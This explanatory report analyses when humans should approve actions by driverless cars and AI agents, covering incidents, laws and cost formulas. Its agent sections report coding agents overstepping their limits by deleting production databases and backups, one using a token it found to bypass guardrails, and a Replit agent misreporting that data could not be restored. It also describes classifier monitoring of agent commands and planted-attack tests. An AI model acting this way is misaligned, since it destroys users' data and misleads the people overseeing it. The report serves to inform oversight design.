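A rough calculation shows why the queue grew. If 1,500 cars send requests for help within a few minutes and 70 agents are available, each agent has about 21 requests. The last car waits more than ten minutes if each request takes 30 seconds, and more than 40 if each takes two minutes. Waymo may have had a different number of agents that day, and the requests didn't all arrive at once, but a staff sized for ordinary days will still be too small when one cause stops half the fleet.

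Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the staffing, but the cars were also following a policy Waymo had chosen, which was to stop and request help when uncertain. This policy is cautious for one car on an ordinary evening but becomes harmful when hundreds of cars follow it during a blackout.

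More agents would have solved only part of the problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Some advice might therefore not have reached a car even if an agent had been free to give it. Some of the cars were also blocking each other, and a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that staff may have to move particular cars first to free the rest. That is difficult if each agent deals with a single car.

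Waymo responded by removing some of the human checks, which it had introduced as a precaution when it was a smaller company. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Removing these checks is probably sensible, because a check that takes 20 minutes in an emergency does more harm than good. However, the 7,000 crossings don't show how the cars would have done without human confirmation, since Waymo has not said how many involved one. To find out, Waymo would need to compare the software's intended decisions with the agents' answers and see how often the agents were right to say no.

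### Four ways to write the law

Lawmakers have reached different conclusions about what a human should do for a car without a driver.

Since 2021, German law has required operators of driverless vehicles to appoint a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. A vehicle that cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule stops in a safe state, and the supervisor decides whether it may, for example, cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree. This requires human approval for rare decisions made at a standstill, when approval is most feasible. But a German supervisor could make the same mistake as the agent in Austin, and would face the same queue in a power cut.

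Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more with who is responsible. If a car may need somebody on board to take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot hold her responsible for how the car drives itself, but she becomes responsible again once the time allowed by a takeover request has run out. If the car needs nobody on board, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. In both cases, the company behind the software is responsible for how the car drives itself. This should make it harder to blame a passenger for a software error, although a user-in-charge who responds in time but badly may still be held responsible. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

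California's updated rules of 28 April 2026 deal more directly with what went wrong in San Francisco. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds. During the power cut, Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to the city. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. The DMV can now limit the size of a fleet, or where, when and in what weather it operates. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did.

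California regulates remote drivers more strictly than remote assistants. Both must meet training standards, but only drivers need a special permit, while assistants need an ordinary driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The original proposal required a permit for both. The distinction makes sense for vehicle handling, but the assistant in Austin affected the car's behaviour as much as a driver would have.

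Companies in California must also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, how long it was stuck, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These reports should show how safe the "safe state" is in practice. But the requirement covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. It apparently excludes a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes while waiting for advice and then continues by itself. On the day of the power cut, this could have excluded most of the 1,500 stalled cars.

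The newest rules come from a UN forum, which on 24 June 2026 adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They include Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The rules rely on a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and on a company-wide system for managing safety, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. A safety case lets a manufacturer choose the mix of software and people if it can defend the choice. If the argument depends on remote staff, regulators should ask for evidence that enough of them will be available on the worst day of the year.

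### Before the car moves and after it stops

It is hard to tell from the crash figures how much human intervention contributes to safety. Companies reported 927 crashes to the federal regulator in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the briefing for California's legislators. Since 2021 they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Many of the crashes may have been another driver's fault, and Waymo alone drives over four million miles a week, so judging whether the cars are safer than human drivers would require a comparison over similar roads and distances. The counts also exclude harm without a collision, such as the delay to the ambulance.

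Individual incidents show more about what people can do. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old ran out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. The car braked by itself but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also a preliminary report, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

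Even if the agent had been watching this car and ready to brake, the car would have travelled about ten metres before it received the command, given a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction and one second to react. Remote supervision is impractical for this kind of emergency, however many people a company hires. A driver in the seat avoids the network delay but still needs to be watching, and Uber's experience suggests that a company cannot assume she will be. Automatic braking is the better protection against a sudden hazard, and nobody should switch it off so that a human can brake instead.

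The agent's work after the collision was useful because the car had stopped and she had minutes to act. An agent can also usefully approve an unusual manoeuvre when the car is at a standstill, provided it stays put while it waits and isn't blocking anyone who urgently needs to pass. Where stopping is dangerous, such as on a railway crossing, the software has to be able to move the car out of danger without help, or the company should keep its cars away from such places.

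People can help most by making decisions that apply to many cars at once. An engineer can lower the software's speed limit for streets around schools, and a manager can withdraw the fleet from a district that has lost power. Withdrawing the fleet takes far less work than answering 1,500 separate requests. Waymo paused its service during the power cut and told its cars to pull over, but by then many were already stuck in traffic.

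## Which actions of AI agents should wait for a human?

A driverless car repeats a fairly small set of actions, such as steering, braking and stopping. An AI agent may read a file, send an email and delete a database within a minute, all for one task. An organisation therefore has to choose a form of oversight for each kind of action rather than for the whole agent.

There is no agreed exact definition of an AI agent, as IMDA acknowledges, but the term usually means software that plans and carries out several steps by itself to reach a goal set by a user. Most current agents run on a large language model. The model produces a tool call, which is an instruction for a tool such as a program that searches the web or changes a database. It then receives the result and produces the next tool call.

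Suppose an accountant tells an agent to close the file of a client who has left. The agent reads the contract, emails a final invoice and deletes the client's records. If it opens the wrong contract, it can open the right one instead. An invoice sent to the wrong client needs an apology and may disclose something private. Deleting the wrong client's records could be permanent. Approving the whole task at the start wouldn't protect the accountant, since the agent chooses its steps afterwards. Approving every step would mean clicking through dozens of harmless ones.

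### What Singapore recommends

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework for agents, published in May 2026, treats reversibility as a factor in how much harm an agent's mistake can do, not in how likely the mistake is. A change is harder to reverse if it creates an obligation, as a contract or a sale does.

The framework recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. It also recommends approval when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Organisations should monitor how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take to respond, because few rejections or very quick answers may mean nobody is really checking.

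IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions that the model might not follow. One of its case studies is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each month's run, the human resources director authorises a maximum total for the bank transfer. This one decision covers every payment, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorisation.

The framework recommends denying an action by default if the approver is unreachable or the agent attempts a new kind of action that has no approval policy. This works well for a deletion, which can nearly always wait until morning, but less well in the middle of a job. If an agent has moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new system when it requests approval, and the approver is asleep, the records may stay split between the two systems overnight. The agent should request approval before it moves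 the first record, or be able to move the 6,000 back.

### Sixty, thirty and ten per cent

Dayos, a Singapore software company, replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

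| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts once the employee who made the request confirms |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

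This is a sensible division of work. If the company receives 1,000 tickets a month, engineers handle or approve 400 and the agent settles the other 600. Tier 3 also shows that an organisation can decline to automate an action at all. But the tiers combine severity and reversibility, so it isn't clear where Dayos would put a trivial action that is permanent, or a serious one that is easy to undo.

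Dayos considers every Tier 1 action reversible, but this is doubtful for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access to a folder in seconds, but an employee who has already read her colleagues' salaries will still know them, and one who has copied the files can keep using them. Granting access is fully reversible only until somebody uses it. After that, how reversible it is depends on what the folder contains.

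The employee who made the request is also poorly placed to confirm it. She has no reason to object if the agent gives her more access than she needs, and if an impostor requests a password reset, the impostor confirms it. A reviewer audits a selection of Tier 1 cases biweekly, which may mean every two weeks. If the selection is 10%, the first audit will miss about nine in ten wrongly granted permissions.

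"Permission modifications" are in Tier 3, so Dayos may let the agent grant only routine access that an employee's job already entitles her to, which would be a reasonable rule. The company could also make the access expire after a day and record which files she opened. If she opened none, withdrawing the access restores the previous situation.

### One action in 125

Reserving human approval for irreversible actions is practical only if such actions are rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' software and had Claude classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent made 500 tool calls a day and a person needed three minutes to check each, checking them all would take 25 hours. Checking only the irreversible ones, about four at that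 rate, would take 12 minutes.

The share of irreversible calls could well be different elsewhere, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can usually return to an earlier version of their work. Claude could see the conversation around each call but not the customer's wider systems, so it could easily have classified a deletion as reversible when the backup didn't work. A task is also more likely than a single call to include an irreversible action. If these actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 calls would have a one in three chance of including at least one.

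Anthropic also estimated that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop "in some way", which covers much more than approval before an action takes effect. Anthropic regards the figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes tedious when a task has many.

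Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, tend to move from approving its actions to supervising it as they gain experience. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right, although an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical context (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

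### The dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring approval by default in new Claude Code sessions for individual subscribers and teams. In "auto mode", a separate classifier checks each tool call and blocks calls that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

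Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. Many users had also turned off the permission checks, which were off at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions.

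To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals imply the following overlap.

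| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The other 110 would have passed both.

The testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the trial, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

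Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Even 17% is a poor rate for a safeguard, especially since the commands were supposed to be obvious.

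The evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

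Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The trial gives little reason to rely on that review when the reviewer has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon. It didn't test reviewers who get only a few requests a day, each stating exactly what they would lose by approving it, and they might do much better.

### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses for data engineers, was watching when an agent deleted his database. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes using Claude Code on 26 February 2026 to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began rebuilding it. He noticed the long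 list of new items and stopped the build.

The agent then started deleting the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to his new computer, and the agent started using it without his noticing. The file listed the live course platform. The agent said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours later.

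Grigorev could have stepped in at any point, and he had already caught one mistake that evening. He knew which command the agent was about to run, but not what it would delete. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Nobody had time to intervene in the second case. PocketOS makes software for rental businesses. In April 2026, an agent it was using deleted its live database in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on an unrelated task when it found a password-like token on a developer's computer. It used the token to send a deletion command directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

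Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the route the agent used had no such delay. Another customer deleted data that way on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum, that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The token also gave access to everything in PocketOS's account, although Railway offers tokens limited to one project. Railway eventually recovered all of PocketOS's data, but the outage lasted about 30 hours.

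Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such incidents, in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The count also can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble.

### Making a deletion reversible

An organisation can sometimes change an action so that it no longer needs to wait for a human. The simplest way is to keep a backup, but a backup protects data only if the command that deletes the original can't also delete the copy. PocketOS's founder wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway stored its backups in the same volume as the database, and the latest one he could recover was three months old. Railway restored the data from disaster backups it kept at another site.

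A backup made at 2 a.m. also lacks everything customers entered between then and a deletion at 11 p.m. Nobody knows whether a backup works until someone has restored it. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform, and every night a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that the database is readable. An agent's claim about whether data can be restored is no substitute for such a test. Fortune (2025) reported that when an agent made by the company Replit deleted a database in July 2025, it told the user that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it himself.

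Delayed execution gives people time to object after an agent has acted. When the agent deletes data, the system hides the data at once but erases it later. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applies to the route the PocketOS agent used, where people previously had nine seconds to intervene. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes a weekday-only database at six on a Friday evening, the data will be gone before anyone returns on Monday. The system should therefore alert a person when the delay begins.

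Delay can also confuse whoever gave the command. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a Railway customer describes repeating a deletion because the data was still visible, although the system had already scheduled it for removal. An agent could make the same mistake and try something more drastic. Delay does not suit every action, since a company that has accidentally published customers' addresses needs to remove them immediately.

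With staging, the agent prepares a set of changes and a person releases them together. Railway's website shows the differences between the current and proposed versions before anything takes effect. Terraform can also list what it would create, change or destroy. Grigorev would have learned far more from a list that included the course database than from the words "terraform destroy". But staging protects a system only if the agent can't change it any other way. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company already had many such protections and that the agent bypassed them by sending its command directly.

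When an action affects people outside the organisation, the organisation can't undo it by restoring a backup. It may be able to offset the effect with a compensating transaction, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. Suppose an agent books a $400 flight and a $300 hotel, then finds that the conference is full. It cancels the hotel for free, but the airline refunds only $250, so undoing the trip costs $150. The agent should have registered for the conference first and booked the flight last, because it had the worst refund terms.

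Compensation gets harder once others have acted on the mistake. A supplier may cancel an order for 1,000 parts before it ships them but not afterwards. The compensating action can also fail, for example if the customer has closed the account that should receive the refund. Compensation can do little after confidential information is disclosed, since a second email asking the recipient to ignore the first doesn't make her forget it. Such disclosures should wait for approval even if the agent could easily send a correction.

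### Agents that wear out their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. A user must pursue her own goal while checking the agent's plan, its tools and the possible consequences of each step. The agent produces this material faster than she can read it, so she begins to approve by habit. She also gradually loses the skill to recognise mistakes, as Bainbridge warned.

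Their most original concern is that this could affect the agents too. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later models on it. If tired users approve confident, simple summaries more readily than careful ones, training will favour the confident, simple ones, which are harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial is consistent with their argument that people tire within a session, but it can't show whether people lose skills over months or years.

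One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people something to read, while an agent asks for permission to act, and people must follow its whole plan to decide whether to approve. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence of adaptation, but as Anthropic itself points out, they may just be attempting harder tasks.

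Mitchell and colleagues want developers to request approval less often and make each request worth reviewing. After an agent finishes a logical unit of work, software could check whatever doesn't need human judgement, and a reviewer could then see all the changes together. Employers should give overseers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. If a reviewer misses an error that her employer planted as a test, she could take a break or get more training. People should not approve actions that benefit them, which would rule out letting an employee at Dayos confirm her own access.

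Some of these measures have drawbacks. A company with three programmers can't easily rotate its overseers, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk that timing each person's reviews of requests can become a way of judging their performance. Initial evidence also suggests that people dislike software that makes them think harder before accepting its answer.

One of their easier remedies is to have the user record her own view before she sees the agent's. Before a deletion, she would write down what she expects to lose. Grigorev would presumably have written "the duplicates from tonight", which would not have matched a list that included his course database. This takes about a minute, which is reasonable for four deletions a day but not for 500 tool calls.

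## How do the factors combine into a choice?

Whether it is worth a user's time to write down what a deletion will destroy depends on how often the agent gets deletions wrong, how much harm a wrong deletion does, how likely the user is to notice the mistake, and how much a backup could restore. A simple formula can combine these factors. It is not an established method and its numbers are invented, but it helps an organisation see which facts it needs to find out.

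### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose software makes a wrong decision with probability p, and an uncorrected error causes a loss of L. A reviewer who checks every decision before it takes effect stops a share s of the errors. People later correct a share a of the errors that get through, and each correction recovers a share r of the loss. Checking one decision costs h in staff time and d in delay.

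Without the reviewer, the average loss per decision is p × L × (1 − a × r). The reviewer prevents a share s of this, so checking beforehand pays when

p × s × L × (1 − a × r) > h + d

In the formula, L is severity, r is reversibility and a is recourse. Whether human involvement is feasible and meaningful mostly affects s, which is zero if the reviewer is always too late or approves everything. The nature of the harm has no separate variable because it matters mainly through its effect on the other factors.

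The table assumes that 2% of decisions are wrong, that an error costs $1,000 and that checking a decision costs $5.

| Situation | s | a | r | Value of checking one decision | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff later correct most errors almost completely | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | $1.45 | No |
| Staff later correct few errors | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.95 | $9.24 | Yes |
| Correction restores nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | $10.00 | Yes |
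| The reviewer stops no errors | 0 | any | any | $0 | No |

The first two rows differ only in how many errors staff correct later. An insurer corrects 8% of its wrongful refusals if one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and 80% of those appeals succeed. With these numbers, dropping the prior check would save money only if staff later corrected more than about 53% of the errors.

The last row stays at zero even if an error costs a million dollars, because severe harm gives more reason to want an effective reviewer but doesn't make the reviewer effective. A weak reviewer may not be worth her cost either. When correcting an error restores nothing, she has to stop more than a quarter of the errors to be worth $5, and the testers in Anthropic's trial rejected fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands.

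*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements. Review reduces the expected loss if the probability that the software is right is below 1 − e − c/L, where e is the probability of an error after review, c is the cost of review and L is the cost of a mistake. The rule does not account for later correction, so it matches the third row. The software is right 98% of the time and review leaves half of its errors, so e is 1%. With c/L at 0.5%, the cutoff is 98.5%, and review reduces the expected loss. If a mistake cost only $100, the cutoff would fall to 94% and review would no longer reduce the expected loss. A company that uses one fixed confidence score to decide what its staff check will therefore review too many items where mistakes are minor and too few where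 they are costly.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision. Suppose the reviewer in the third row stops half of the errors but also wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions she stops 100 errors and introduces 98, so the value of each check falls from $10 to 20 cents.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a break-even point for a reviewer whose answer replaces the software's: she raises accuracy only if she is right more often than the software on the cases she receives. That is hard if she reviews every case and the software is 98% accurate, but much easier if a filter sends her only doubtful cases, of which the software gets perhaps 60% right.

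Unsuccessful reviews also take staff time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food aid payments in the United States, in which AI flags possible errors for staff. If staff corrected every real error that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions would reach the study's target. If they corrected only 60%, 17 would, and the failed corrections would still take up time. Adding ordinary review of cases without flags would raise these numbers to 27 and 24.

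A check also causes longer delays as the workload rises. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how a reviewer who spends longer on one task delays the others. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and reviews that average five minutes, a case takes an average of 25 minutes from arrival to decision if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 100 minutes at 95%. Organisations can reduce the delay without hurrying the reviewer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that an agent waiting for approval of one action should continue with any steps that don't depend on it.

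Correcting errors also costs money, which favours checking beforehand. This changes the result in the first row only if each correction costs more than about $394.

An organisation may not know the error rate, p, especially for new software. If it tests 100 decisions and finds no errors, the true rate could still be almost 3%. In the third row, review becomes worthwhile at 1%. The organisation would need 299 decisions without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%, by the method in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. The decisions also have to be independent, so 299 invoices from one supplier would be much weaker evidence.

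A small group can suffer most of the errors without this showing in the average error rate. Suppose the error rate is 1% for nine tenths of applicants and 11% for the remaining tenth, which still averages 2%. With the other numbers from the first row, a check is worth 73 cents for most applicants but $7.98 for the smaller group. Checking only that group's cases would be worth the cost, although the organisation should also find out why the software makes so many more errors in them.

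The costs and benefits of review also usually fall on different people. A lender pays the reviewer, while the applicant bears most of the loss. If the lender counts only its own $100 share of a $1,000 loss, it will stop checking in every row of the table.

Finally, the formula can't settle whether somebody has a right to a human decision. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, considers algorithms inadequate for some decisions, such as those in the justice system, because these decisions require attention to ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods. A defendant could reasonably object to a prison sentence from software even if the software made fewer mistakes than judges. Where the law requires a human decision, the organisation must provide one whatever the result of the calculation.

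### When harm is permanent and too fast to stop

The hardest case combines the last two rows of the table, because nobody can stop the error or repair the harm. The value of review is then zero, but the formula only compares automation with review to automation without it. An organisation might misread the zero as permission to run the software without a reviewer, when it needs another comparison to decide whether to automate at all.

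With no effective reviewer and no repair, the software's errors cost an average of $20 per decision. Suppose a clerk could make the same decision for $12 and would be wrong once in 200 times, which adds an average of $5 in error costs. The clerk then costs $17 per decision, so the software is the worse choice even if it costs nothing to run.

The first option is therefore **not to automate**. Suppose a hospital is considering software that adjusts the flow of a strong painkiller into a patient's vein. An overdose can stop the patient's breathing within minutes. If nurses can control the pump well enough by hand, the hospital doesn't need the software, and the impossibility of having a person approve each adjustment doesn't justify buying it.

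If the software would help patients considerably, the hospital can next try to **slow the process**. It could let the software raise the flow by at most a tenth each hour, so a nurse has time to see how the patient responds. The hospital has to count any longer time in pain as a harm. Some processes can't be slowed, such as emergency braking, which would be useless if it had to wait for a person's approval.

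The hospital can also **set limits in advance**. A doctor chooses a maximum dose for this patient, and the pump enforces it. As with a trading firm's order limits, a maximum that allows every legitimate use will also allow some harmful ones.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why such limits shouldn't depend on a quick human response. Its flight control software could repeatedly push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and Boeing relied on pilots to counteract it. According to the EDPS, poor transparency and inadequate training made it hard for pilots to override the system, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once in each event. Pilots also received better training, but the new limits work even if a pilot is confused.

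The next option is to **add a safe state** that the system can reach without help. The pump could stop when a sensor detects slow breathing, and sound an alarm because the drug already in the patient's blood will keep acting. If the drug maintains blood pressure, stopping would be dangerous, so the pump might instead hold its last safe rate until a nurse comes. Stopping is also dangerous for a driverless vehicle on a railway crossing.

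The last option is to **supervise the whole system instead of each decision**. A pharmacist who compares all the pumps every week may notice that the software gives older patients too high a dose, and lower their dose limits. This helps future patients but not one who has already stopped breathing, so it can't be the only safeguard when a single error may be fatal.

The hospital could use several of these options together. If the remaining risk is too high, it has to return to the first option, which is to leave the software out. The remaining risk of automatic emergency braking in cars is acceptable because people would be less safe without it, not because a human is too slow to approve each use.

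### The rules in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) covers AI that writes software, defends it and tests it for weaknesses. It uses rules instead of a formula to determine how much autonomy the AI may have for an action. The rules are based on five criteria: the action's consequences, its reversibility, whether a competent person has time to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the system's inputs.

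The first three are close to severity, reversibility and feasibility in Singapore's framework. The other two are useful additions, particularly for AI agents that read emails or web pages from strangers. None of the five covers recourse, an omission that matters little when a system blocks a computer but a great deal when it refuses somebody a benefit.

| Most autonomy allowed | Main conditions | Example |
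|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Undo is fast and automatic, severity is low, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| Human over the loop, with pre-set limits | Undo is easy or the independent check is strong, and there is no time for review; or only one condition in the row above fails | Blocking a suspicious source for a limited time |
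| Human in the loop | Severity is high or undo is difficult, and there is time for review | Adding code that controls who can log in |
| Software only advises | The independent check is weak, and either severity is high or attackers may influence the inputs | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

People always decide some matters, such as changing the limits or retraining a model. For everything else, the form of oversight can change when the organisation gets better at undoing mistakes. Disconnecting a live server, for example, needs human approval unless the organisation has tested a way to restore it automatically. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".

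For actions too fast to review, Ghanem would either let the system act within pre-set limits or not automate. The article is inconsistent about when limits are enough. The text requires the actions to be reversible, but the table also accepts a strong independent check instead. The text's version would exclude airbags, since nobody can undo their inflation. The table's version seems better, provided engineers can test thoroughly for the failures that matter.

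The rules and the cost comparison can also give different answers for trivial actions. Suppose an agent wants to send a routine email that can't be recalled, there is time for a person to review it, and no independent check exists. Ghanem's table requires approval. But if a mistake would cost $10 and the other numbers match the third row of the cost table, the review is worth 10 cents and costs $5. The cost comparison gives the more sensible answer, as long as the email really is routine. The Dayos tiers leave a similar gap for actions that are trivial but permanent.

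Ghanem's most useful idea may be to measure whether a check is independent. Suppose a program makes an error in 2% of tasks, and a second program that checks its work misses 20% of the errors that testers plant. If the two programs fail independently, 0.4% of tasks will contain an uncaught error. But if the second program learned from similar data, it may miss 60% of the first program's errors, which would leave uncaught errors in 1.2% of tasks, three times as many.

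A human reviewer may likewise miss more of the software's own errors than of planted ones, so an organisation that estimates s should also have someone thoroughly re-examine a sample of the real decisions she approved.

Ghanem reports no new experiment, and acknowledges that physical systems would need separate treatment because their actions are often irreversible. There is good evidence that AI can work unsupervised in an isolated test environment. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws under a strict ban on human help. It is less certain that auditing a sample of limited actions catches more errors than approving every action when there are many. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis and explains how to test it.

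### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but mostly leaves its form open. *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state.

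Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires approval of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The Act gives reversibility no explicit role in choosing oversight measures, although its definition of a "serious incident", in AGORA's copy, includes irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that agents performing irreversible actions need real-time controls, such as asking for confirmation before a high-impact action. It also cites a legal scholar's concern that the overseer becomes a "liability sponge", much like the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone.

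A supplier can't avoid these duties by adding a person to the process. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems confirm that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status.

EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking compliance, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's copy of the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the amended dates, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows them alongside the earlier ones.

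| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if somebody significantly changes their design afterwards. A bank could therefore install credit-scoring software in November 2027 and keep using it without complying with Article 14, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

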